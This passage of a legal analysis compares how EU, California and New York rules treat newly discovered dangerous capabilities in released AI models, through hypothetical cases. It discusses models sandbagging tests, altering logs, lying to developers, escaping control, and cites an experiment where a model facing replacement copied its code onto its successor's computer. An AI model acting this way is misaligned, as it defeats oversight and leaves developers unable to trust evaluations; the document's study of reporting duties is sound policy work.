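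A finding may also reveal a fault in the company's methods. Measure 1.3 requires signatories to reassess their Framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its adequacy or their adherence to it. Case C would probably require an early reassessment, because a company whose model can fool its tests may have the same problem with its other models. The company must give the Office an updated Framework within five business days of confirming the update. Because a Framework describes procedures rather than individual models, the update might reveal little about the capability.

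### Providers outside the Code and older models

A provider that did not sign the Code does not have to follow these steps. It still has the duties in Article 55(1), and under Article 55(2) it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the same choice between the Code and adequate alternatives. CSET reported in July 2025 that Meta would not sign and that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support.

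CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigour the Commission will want from providers that have not signed it. A provider with no process for handling discoveries after release could hardly claim to be assessing the risks of its model's use. It would be harder to fault a provider that reassessed and fixed the problem but did not inform the AI Office, because Article 55(1)(b) does not mention informing anyone. The voluntary Code therefore supplements the Act with an important commitment to report changes in the risk assessment without waiting for a request.

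The Code's statement of objectives says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET writes that regulators will presume a signatory complies, but under Article 55(2), only compliance with European harmonised standards gives providers the formal presumption of conformity.

Article 111(3) sets special rules for models on the market before 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Until the transition period for these models ends on 2 August 2027, a provider that discovers a dangerous capability in one of them probably has no duty under Article 55 to reassess the risk.

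It is less clear whether the AI Office can already investigate such a model. If the transition period only gives providers more time to comply, the Office might already be able to use its power to investigate systemic risks. But the European Commission says in its FAQ that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these models, which suggests that the Office cannot use its powers over them until then.

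Under the Code, a finding about an older model could matter sooner. Models released before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as reference models without a full assessment. If a company relied on one of them to reduce its work on a newer model, the discovery of a dangerous capability in the older model could end that exemption.

### What the AI Office can do without waiting for a report

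The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can also investigate on its own initiative. None of its powers requires harm to have occurred, but their thresholds differ.

| Power | Threshold | Must the provider have broken a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" | No |
| Request for information (Article 91) | None for documents drawn up under Articles 53 and 55; other information must be necessary to assess compliance | No |
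| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | Insufficient information to assess compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | No |
| Mitigation measures (Article 93(1)(b)) | "Serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk after an evaluation | No |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93(1)(c)) | "Necessary and appropriate" | No |
| Urgent interim measures (2026 implementing regulation) | Urgency because of a risk of serious damage | Yes, on a first view of the evidence |
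| Fines (Article 101) | Intent or negligence | Yes, or it must have failed to cooperate |

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office, may send the Office a reasoned alert under the European Commission's *Article 90*, including facts it has gathered on its own initiative. The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes these alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, although under Article 90 the Commission decides whether to act. The panel could respond quickly in Case A once it had the researchers' results, but in Case B it would have no evidence on which to base an alert.

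The European Commission's easiest power to use is requesting information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the documents that providers draw up under Article 55, including records of adversarial testing, even if it does not suspect a problem. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do so, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. An alert can prompt an evaluation, but the Office does not need one. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can get a model's weights and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what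 the evaluators are doing. With this access, evaluators could look for capabilities that ordinary customers would never see.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to request mitigation measures only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition, which is odd because a recall is more drastic. The general EU principle of proportionality would probably still require strong evidence for a recall. Although these measures are framed as requests, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

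Evaluations and negotiations may take too long when a model has a dangerous capability. The implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), therefore allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. But these measures require a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. A provider that tested carefully, found a dangerous capability and promptly reassessed the risk may not have infringed the Act, in which case the Commission would have to rely on Article 93.

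Fines also depend on the provider's conduct. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a requested measure. Failing to volunteer a capability finding is not a separate ground for a fine. A signatory of the Code that broke its promise to update a Model Report could be fined only if its conduct also infringed the Act, most likely by breaching the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

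The July 2026 amendment appears not to have changed these duties and powers. The Commission's texts of Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101, consolidated to 27 July 2026, show no changes, and the Future of Life Institute's summary of the amendment mentions none to Article 90. The amendment also gave the AI Office exclusive oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). This may help the Office investigate a chatbot and its underlying model together, but it adds no duty to report capabilities.

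### Case B from discovery to the AI Office

Assume that the developer in Case B, whose staff discover that its model can carry out a major cyberattack, released the model after August 2025 and has signed the Code.

Before the developer found anything, its judgement determined which tests it ran after release and how much effort it put into elicitation. If it had run only quick automated tests, it might never have discovered the capability, and the AI Office would not have learned of it.

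Someone then has to decide whether to believe the result. The attack took place on an isolated test network, and a manager could reasonably point out that a real target might have had people watching for intruders. That is a good reason to run more tests, but it could also be an excuse to ignore the result, and the Office would not know which had happened.

If the developer accepts the result, it must decide whether the finding materially undermines the justification in its Model Report. If the justification is that the model cannot carry out such attacks, the finding clearly does. But if the developer assumed that the model might have this ability and relied on filters and account checks, it could conclude that its justification still holds, in which case the finding would not lead to an update to the Office. This decision gives the developer more room than any other in Case B to withhold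 the finding in good faith.

Once the developer accepts that it has reasonable grounds for an update, it must send one to the Office, even if the new assessment concludes that the risk is acceptable. It can still influence the timing. If it spends two weeks checking the result, four weeks on new evaluations and two weeks obtaining internal approval, the Office could receive the report as late as the end of the ninth week. If the model had instead caused a serious cybersecurity breach at a real company, the developer would have had five days to report it after learning of the model's involvement.

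The AI Office may still learn of the finding if the developer decides not to update the report. Under Measure 10.1, the developer must document its evaluations and keep track of key decisions in its risk assessment, and the Office can ask for both. The next six-monthly update should also include the result, unless one of the exceptions applies. A routine request for every cyber evaluation since release would reveal the finding, and the developer would risk a fine if it left the result out. But the Office would have to make that request without a specific reason, because nobody outside the company knows about the finding.

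## California's definition of a critical safety incident

Under SB 53, frontier developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. In section 22757.11(d), the California Legislature gave the term four alternative meanings:

- **Theft or tampering:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
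- **Catastrophic risk:** harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

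Under California's definition, theft, catastrophic risk and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if harm follows, much as in the EU definition. Deception counts even if nobody is hurt, so a capability finding is reportable only if it involves deception.

### Theft and tampering

The theft clause is about what people do to a model's weights. A researcher who discovers a new ability through the ordinary interface has not touched the weights, so the clause rarely applies to capability findings.

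The theft of a model's weights is reportable under this clause only if somebody dies or is hurt. Any bodily injury to one person is enough, but property damage is not. The AI Office treats such a theft as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt.

In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, explains that theft matters before anyone is hurt because a thief with full control of the weights can train away the model's safeguards. A copy running on the thief's computers may then cause an injury months later, and the developer may never learn that the theft led to it.

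SB 53 defines the term again in the chapter that protects whistleblowers. That definition also covers a theft that leads only to property damage. The Act gives no reason for the difference, but both definitions require some kind of harm.

### Harm from a catastrophic risk

SB 53 does not define "materialization". In the usual sense, a risk materialises when the feared outcome happens. A lawyer might argue that a risk also materialises when it first comes into existence, for instance when a model is found to be able to help with a biological weapon. Even on that reading, the discovery would not be reportable, because the clause covers only *harm* resulting from the materialisation.

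The definition is less clear about how much harm there must be. Suppose a terrorist releases a pathogen with a model's expert help, in an attack that could have killed thousands, but doctors contain the outbreak after three deaths.

A developer could argue that it has nothing to report under this clause because a catastrophic risk materialises only when losses pass the statutory level of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July version of the bill, gives this argument some support. It describes the threshold for catastrophic risk, then 100 people, as one under which "only the most dire situations are captured".

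On the other reading, the dangerous event must occur, but its consequences can be smaller than feared. The Legislature set no minimum amount of "harm". If a catastrophic risk materialised only once there were more than 50 casualties, the words "harm resulting from" would add very little. A report made after the fifty-first death would also tell the government little it had not already learned from the news. This reading would not make every small injury reportable, since the event must still have carried a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe.

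The lower threshold seems the better reading, though the text leaves enough doubt for a company to contest it. The dispute doesn't affect capability findings, because they involve no harm of any size.

### Loss of control

The Act doesn't define "loss of control" either. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which suggests that both developers and users can lose control. A model that copies itself to an outside computer would be a clear example. An agent that keeps working after its user has ordered it to stop would probably count too.

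The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes loss of control more broadly, as models operating in harmful ways "without the direct control of a human overseer". Many users now want their agents to work without direct control. If a model steering a warehouse robot misjudges a distance and breaks a worker's arm, a prosecutor could call this a loss of control even though the company could call it an ordinary error.

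Proof that a model *could* escape is not a loss of control, and even an actual escape is reportable under this clause only if it injures someone. If a model escaped and wiped a company's servers without hurting anyone, the incident would not be reportable under this clause, but the developer would still have to consider the clauses on catastrophic risk and deception.

### A model that deceives its developer

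The deception clause defines an incident as "a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques", so, read literally, the model itself is the incident. The other clauses define an incident as harm or as an event that causes it. The difference is probably loose drafting, but it confirms that the deception need not lead to any particular outcome.

The model must still act, because the clause's verb is "uses". A finding that a model is able to deceive its developer is not enough. The clause therefore covers one kind of conduct, which may reveal a dangerous capability, but not dangerous capabilities in general.

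SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", but altering a log, lying about an action or deliberately failing a test (sandbagging) would surely qualify. A mistake would not, because the model must use the techniques "to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring, which implies some purpose. Purpose is hard to prove in a model, but a developer might look at the reasoning the model writes before answering, or check whether it fails only in what appear to be tests.

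The deception apparently does not have to succeed, since "to subvert" describes an aim. A developer that caught its model immediately could argue that its monitoring had worked and nothing was subverted, but under that reading, developers would have to report only the deceptions they initially missed.

The clause covers deception only if it is aimed at the frontier developer. It doesn't cover a model that deceives customers or another company's security staff unless the model also deceives its developer. Outside evaluators are a borderline case, because deceiving them is arguably deceiving the developer if the developer hired them, but probably not if they work independently.

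The words "controls or monitoring" clearly include filters, access restrictions and logging of a model's actions. It is less clear whether they include tests of what a model can do. A developer could argue that monitoring means observing a model in use, and that a test is an "assessment", the word SB 53 uses elsewhere for examining catastrophic risk. But developers rely on test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model that behaves deceptively in tests may face weaker controls for as long as it is on the market, so there is a good argument that it has subverted those controls.

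### Deception during an evaluation

Researchers often build scenarios to see whether a model will deceive them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions an experiment in which a model that was due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. SB 53 does not require a developer to report such behaviour when it results from an evaluation designed to provoke it. The exclusion is sensible, because having to report every successful test would give developers a reason to run fewer of them.

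The exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. For example, a company might test whether a model can find flaws in software, and the model might alter a log to hide that it copied the answers. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, so on a plain reading the deception can count as a critical safety incident, even though it happened in a laboratory and affected nobody outside.

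A developer might object that it designs all its safety tests to bring out any dangerous behaviour, including deception. If such a general description were enough for the exclusion to apply, the exclusion would cover almost every evaluation and the word "designed" would lose most of its effect.

Evaluations with mixed purposes are harder to classify. If a test of hacking skill includes a scene that tempts the model to lie, a lie in that scene appears to be excluded. A statistical check for sandbagging detects deception but does not provoke it, so a test that includes one is difficult to describe as designed to elicit deception. Test plans written beforehand would be the best evidence of what the developer intended.

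The exclusion depends on where the model deceived its developer, not where the developer discovered the deception. If staff first see deceptive behavior in an excluded experiment and then find the same behavior in records of ordinary use, the behavior in those records can be reportable. An incident that meets the definition still meets it if the developer later reproduces the behavior in a purpose-built test.

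### Materially increased catastrophic risk

Much deception is unrelated to catastrophe. A coding agent may tell its developer that a program passed checks the agent never ran. This could be deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, but it is unlikely to show a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The last condition in the clause excludes such cases by requiring the model to act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

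SB 53 uses the word "increased" without giving a baseline for comparison. The choice of baseline matters when a model has had a hidden ability since its release, because the actual danger may be no greater than it was on the day of release but much greater than the developer had estimated.

The developer's estimate seems the more natural baseline. Deception can *demonstrate* an increase by revealing that the risk is greater than the developer thought. The definition of catastrophic risk also supports this reading, because it includes only foreseeable risks. An unforeseeable danger becomes foreseeable once somebody discovers it, so a discovery can create a catastrophic risk in the legal sense even if the model hasn't changed. Still, a developer could reasonably argue that the Legislature meant a change in the danger itself.

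"Demonstrates" also requires fairly strong evidence. If the records only suggest that a model may have concealed something serious, the developer can say that they don't yet demonstrate anything.

A developer could also argue, based on the phrase "in a manner", that a sandbagging model which only chooses wrong answers on a test is not deceiving in a catastrophic manner. But a model can use the same technique to hide an ability to write poetry or an ability to design a pathogen, so judging the risk requires considering what the model concealed as well as how. A reading that ignored the hidden ability would exclude some of the most worrying deceptions.

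### How the bill changed in 2025

The definition was much broader in the version of 8 July 2025, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces. The theft clause read "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", with no mention of injury. The deception clause already excluded evaluations designed to elicit deception, but it did not require an increase in catastrophic risk.

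The July bill also defined "dangerous capability" as "the capacity of a foundation model" to do certain things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon or conduct a cyberattack. At the committee's hearing on 16 July, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add a fifth kind of critical safety incident, "Attaining a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk threshold" for the first time. Each developer would have set the thresholds in its own published safety protocol.

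| | Bill of 8 July | Amendments agreed on 16 July | Law signed on 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | No harm needed | No harm needed | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to "rights in money or property" | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | No harm or increased risk needed | No harm or increased risk needed | Materially increased catastrophic risk, but no harm |
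| Reaching a capability threshold | Not included | Reportable the first time | Not included |

The committee approved the bill after adding these and other requirements, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that day. LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB53* (2025), dates the resulting amendment to 17 July.

The fifth alternative would have made some capability findings reportable without any harm or deception, but not all of them. A developer could have set its thresholds high, and "for the first time" was ambiguous. If one of a company's models had already crossed a threshold, it was unclear whether the phrase would cover a second model that crossed it. It was also unclear whether a model "attains" a capability when it acquires the ability or when the developer discovers it. A company that discovered an old ability late could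 have argued that the model had attained it before anyone looked for it.

The threshold alternative disappeared before the final vote. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September version, still says developers had to disclose capability thresholds in their protocols and transparency reports, but it describes the reporting system as one for incidents "that have materialized". The alternative may already have been removed by then, though a summary is weak evidence of the timing.

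Legislators narrowed the bill further on 5 September, limiting reports of stolen or altered weights to cases of injury or death, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated 11 September, lists ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. These included limiting certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm" and folding the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk".

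That merger removed the word "capacity". The July bill defined a dangerous capability as something a model had the capacity to do. The enacted definition of catastrophic risk instead refers to an incident in which a model is doing one of the listed things: "providing" help with a weapon, "engaging in" a cyberattack or "evading" control. Capabilities still matter to the assessment of risk, but the enacted law lacks the term that could have made them reportable on their own.

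Nobody has publicly explained these edits in detail. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked why individual edits were made, Wiener's staff said they were unable to answer. Wiener went through many of the late changes at the 11 September hearing but did not mention the definition of an incident, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

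The California Legislature's floor analysis quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, which feared that companies might face investigation over "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". The group was objecting to the definition of catastrophic risk, but its objection applies at least as well to a duty to report capabilities.

Courts often treat the removal of a specific provision as a sign that legislators decided against it. The inference is stronger here than for the EU's AI Act, because California's deleted alternative made crossing a capability threshold an incident in itself, while the wording that EU legislators deleted would still have required an incident. California's legislators may have dropped the alternative for another reason, such as thinking the published frameworks would provide the same information, but they still chose not to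 make crossing a threshold an incident.

### The argument from purpose

The best argument for a broader reading starts with finding (m), which discusses responding if "advanced capabilities emerge" and declares that timely reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A newly discovered dangerous capability is such a risk. Section 5(b) directs that the Act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". Together, these passages seem to give a court grounds to read the definition as covering a dangerous capability that has not yet hurt anyone.

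The committee's July text had no equivalent of finding (m). Legislators added it later, during the same weeks that they narrowed the definition. They may have wanted to keep early warning as a goal even as they removed the clearest way of achieving it.

In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also described reporting as a way to prevent harm, saying the system should ensure that "potential harms are identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes". The committee's example of an incident that needs an immediate call to law enforcement is "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon". A developer might detect this before anyone released the weapon, but under the enacted text, the discovery would be a critical safety incident only if harm had occurred or the model had deceived its developer.

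This is a reason to doubt that the definition serves its purpose well, but it does not change what the definition covers. The Legislature wrote that a critical safety incident "means any of the following", which makes the list complete, and three of the four items expressly require harm. Liberal construction, like purpose in EU law, can settle an ambiguity, but it does not allow a court to delete "results in death or bodily injury" or restore an alternative that legislators removed. The committee's example also comes from a staff analysis of the bill that records the decision to narrow certain incidents to actual harm.

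Finding (m) does not clearly conflict with the definition, because it describes the benefits of reporting *critical safety incidents*, which is the defined term. Reports of these incidents can reveal some new capabilities even if the definition doesn't cover all of them. A report of deception may describe an ability that a model had concealed, and a report of an injury may be the first evidence that a model could cause one. Other findings support restraint, including one that calls for "targeted interventions". Fairness is also a concern, because a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and a court would hesitate to impose it for failing to report something the text doesn't mention.

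Finding (m) and the liberal-construction clause are more useful where the text is ambiguous. They support the lower threshold for harm from a catastrophic risk, a broad reading of "monitoring" that includes capability tests, and a narrow reading of the exclusion for evaluations. Each reading would give the state more information and be consistent with the Act's wording.

SB 53 provides no obvious administrative way to add capabilities to the list. The Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year and recommend changes to the Legislature, but this required review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that recognise equivalent federal reporting rules. The Act does not expressly allow either body to redefine a critical safety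 incident.

### Cases A, B and C in California

**Case A**, the finding about a biological weapon, is not a critical safety incident. The researchers did not gain access to the weights, nobody suffered harm and the model remained under control. The researchers may have disguised their requests to get past the model's refusals, but the definition covers deception by the model against its developer.

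The exclusion for public information might mean that there was no catastrophic risk, but the developer doesn't need to decide whether it does. Because there was no harm or deception, the discovery isn't a critical safety incident either way.

In **Case B**, the developer's staff authorised the model's cyberattack and confined it to an isolated network, so they did not lose control of the model and the attack damaged nothing. The finding may well show a catastrophic risk, but SB 53 does not count discovering such a risk as an incident. Under the July 2025 amendments, the developer might have had to report the finding if the attack crossed one of the developer's own thresholds for the first time.

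The answer for Case B could depend on why the staff's earlier tests missed the ability. There is still no incident if the tests were too easy or too short, but the developer would have to consider the deception clause if the model deliberately failed them.

**Case C** already involves deception, because the model hid a dangerous ability from its developer. If it hid the ability by sandbagging, it used a deceptive technique against the developer. The deception took place during evaluations, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. It does not apply if the developer designed these evaluations to measure dangerous abilities.

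The developer's best defences in Case C would be that capability tests are not "controls or monitoring", and that the deception does not demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk. The first is weak if the developer relied on the tests to choose the model's safeguards. The second depends on how dangerous the hidden ability is. The increase is hard to deny if the model can carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack without supervision, and the developer released it with light safeguards because the model had failed the relevant tests. Hiding an ability to cause only minor damage would not demonstrate such an increase.

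Case C is therefore probably reportable in California even though nobody has been hurt, whereas it is not a serious incident under the AI Act. The developer would first need evidence that the model had failed its tests on purpose. If customers had only found a better way to prompt the model, there would be no deception and therefore no critical safety incident, even if the ability were just as dangerous.

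## New York's change from "safety incident" to "critical safety incident"

New York's law now defines a critical safety incident exactly as California's does, but its first version did not. The legislature passed that version of the RAISE Act, bill S6953-B, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). Changes that Hochul had agreed on with legislators became a second bill, S8828, signed in March 2026. This bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment, repealed the first text and replaced it under the same name and article number, so many descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 no longer match the law.

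### The definition signed in December 2025

The first text required large developers to report a "safety incident". As Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* sets out, a "known incidence of critical harm" always counted. So did an event of one of four kinds, if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested;
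- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorised access or escape of a model's weights;
- the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", including controls on modifying a model;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

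An event of a listed kind was therefore reportable even if nobody was hurt. *RTFB: The RAISE Act* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a supporter's reading of the bill, describes the test as something going wrong "in a way that makes you more worried about risk". This is loose, but it captures the most important feature of the wording, that the event had to provide evidence. The more natural reading is that it was enough for an event to reveal a larger risk than the developer had assumed, though a developer could have argued that the risk itself must also have increased.

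The wording closely follows SB 1047, an earlier California bill by Senator Wiener that legislators passed in August 2024 and the governor vetoed. The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" by one of four means. These are almost the same as New York's four, so New York has borrowed its definition of an incident from California twice.

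New York's 2025 text was better suited to capability findings than SB 1047. Under SB 1047, the incident itself had to increase the risk, and a developer could have argued that a laboratory discovery doesn't increase it. New York required only evidence of an increased risk. SB 1047 also limited unauthorised use to use that would "cause or materially enable critical harm", a condition that New York left out.

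### Cases A, B and C under the 2025 text

In **Case A**, outside researchers get expert-level help with a biological weapon from a released model. If the developer had filters meant to block such help, letting the request through was arguably a critical failure of a technical control, and the developer would probably have had to report it. Unauthorised use is a weaker basis for a report. The researchers may have broken the developer's terms of use, but "unauthorized" could refer only to people who have no permission to use the model at all.

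Coverage might also have depended on how much of the model's help was already in published papers. The 2025 definition of critical harm did not expressly exclude public information, but a developer could have argued that a model that repeats a published recipe does not "materially enable" harm.

The answer for Case A is less clear if the developer had no filters because it thought the model was too weak to need them. No filter could then have failed, so this developer would have had a better argument against reporting than a more cautious developer that had used filters. The state might have replied that the tests before release were an "administrative control", because the decision to release depended on them, and that this control had failed. That argument would make almost any dangerous capability reportable if the developer's tests had missed it. The definition's only example of a control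 is a restriction on modifying a model, which suggests that the drafters had barriers in mind rather than measurements. But the word "any" is broad, and a court could have accepted either view.

**Case B** was probably not a safety incident. The finding is strong evidence of an increased risk, but the definition also required an event of a listed kind. The developer's staff asked the model to carry out the cyberattack, they were authorised to use it, and its weights stayed where they were. Evaluators often test a model without its usual safeguards, and in that case no safeguard failed either, so the state would have needed the argument about release tests. If the safeguards were on and the model attacked anyway, the developer would have had to consider whether this counted as a failure of controls.

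**Case C** fits the 2025 text best. A model that deliberately does badly in tests is doing something no user requested, and if it is hiding a dangerous ability, its behaviour is evidence of an increased risk. Under the 2025 text, the state would not have had to prove that the model was trying to subvert its developer's controls, which the deception clause requires.

The 2025 definition also did not exclude evaluations designed to elicit deception. If researchers built a scenario to test whether a model would sabotage its successor, and the model did so unprompted, the developer might have had to report the result. Such a requirement would have given the state more information, but it could also have discouraged developers from running these experiments.

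### What the March 2026 amendment changed

The New York State Senate's text of S8828 replaced the 2025 definition of "safety incident" with California's four alternative definitions of "critical safety incident". Only the one covering deception can make an incident reportable without harm. Cases A and B are not critical safety incidents in New York, and Case C probably is, for the same reasons as in California.

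| | Text signed in December 2025 | Text signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is harm necessary? | No, if an event of a listed kind provides evidence of increased risk | Yes, except for deception of the developer |
| Scale of the feared harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who must report | Large developers, identified mainly by spending over $100 million on computation for training | All frontier developers |
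| Who receives reports | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment narrowed the set of reportable events but required more companies to report them. It also removed the 2025 law's deployment ban. Under that ban, a developer that learned its model was dangerous could arguably have broken the law by continuing to offer it, whether or not the discovery was a reportable incident.

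New York's change is weaker evidence of legislators' views on capabilities than California's deletion of its threshold alternative. California removed a specific item that mentioned dangerous capabilities, while New York replaced an entire article. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments addressed Hochul's concerns by aligning the law with California's. Legislators may have cared more about having one standard for both states than about any particular kind of incident, but the amendments still removed a definition that could have covered Case A.

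The first text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a simple count was 19 March 2026. On 27 March, Hochul signed the amendment that moved the date to 1 January 2027. The 2025 definition may therefore have technically been in force for about a week, although for practical purposes the legislature replaced it before anyone had to comply.

The amended law keeps the 2025 text's 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's usual 15 days. It also creates a new office funded by large developers. It has no whistleblower protections of its own.

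Legislators also added findings, including finding 9, which copies California's passage about capabilities that "emerge". Like California's version, it cannot widen the definition of "critical safety incident", and New York's amended text also lacks California's instruction to interpret the law liberally. Finding 9 is more useful as a guide to the new office's power to make rules.

### Whether the new office could require capability reports

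Section 1429 authorises the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency, consistent with the article's purpose. The section gives three examples: information after a critical safety incident, the sharing of plans and protocols, and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office. California's SB 53 has no obvious equivalent.

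Suppose the office wanted a rule requiring large developers to report any new evidence that a released model had crossed one of their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

The word "additional" supports the rule. The statute already requires reports of critical safety incidents, so a power to consider additional reports must extend to something else. The three examples follow the phrase "including but not limited to", so the list is open. The rule would also serve the purposes in the legislature's findings, including finding 9 and finding 4, which mentions the value of "access to information regarding, and increased awareness of, frontier AI capabilities". The office could leave the definition of a critical safety incident unchanged by creating a separate kind of notice with its own name and deadline.

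Opponents would first point out that the office may "consider" additional requirements, whereas the previous sentence authorises it to "adopt" rules that implement the article. On a strict reading, the office could study whether to require capability reports but would have to ask the legislature to impose the requirement. This reading seems too narrow, since an agency generally does not need permission to consider something, and the sentence appears in a section titled "Rulemaking authority".

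Opponents can make a better argument from the examples. Courts often interpret general words in light of the specific items listed with them, and all three examples concern incidents or documents that the statute already covers. A report on a newly discovered capability would be a new kind of disclosure, triggered by something legislators left out of the definition of an incident.

New York's courts also limit how much policy an agency can make. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a public health council had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on any. A developer would argue that a capability rule is similar, because the legislature repealed a broader reporting duty. But the health council relied on a very general power to protect public health, while section 1429 specifically mentions additional reporting. The 2025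 definition also did not mention capabilities, so its repeal was not a clear decision against reporting them.

A modest rule would probably survive a legal challenge. It would be safest if it applied only to large developers, used the thresholds they must already describe in their frameworks, and required a short notice separate from the incident system. A rule that declared every dangerous capability a critical safety incident would contradict the statute's definition and probably fail.

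If the office required a notice in the form of a document, the requirement should be enforceable, because the attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to "transmit a compliant document" required under the article. Keeping the notice confidential would be harder, because the Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's public-records law but does not expressly exempt other reports created by rule. To protect a notice explaining how a model helps with a pathogen, the office would need to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for records that could endanger someone's life or safety.

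Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking authority broad and expects that it may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity. The sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists the power to issue rules among the protections that go beyond California's. But the department does not appear to have proposed a rule on capability findings. The steps reported so far are organisational. In September 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time hire. In November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, and EconoTimes gave 1 January 2027 as the deadline for large developers to register. Spangler (2026) also reported Hochul's comment that the state could require safeguards like an AI "kill switch". Section 1429 would be a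 doubtful basis for that, because the additional requirements it mentions concern reporting and publication.

The office may pass incident reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports among states. If capability notices were shared the same way, a New York rule requiring them could also inform other states.

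The office could also recommend that legislators add capability findings to the definition. From January 2028, it must publish an annual report that includes any recommended updates to the article.

### Whether an incident needs harm in Illinois

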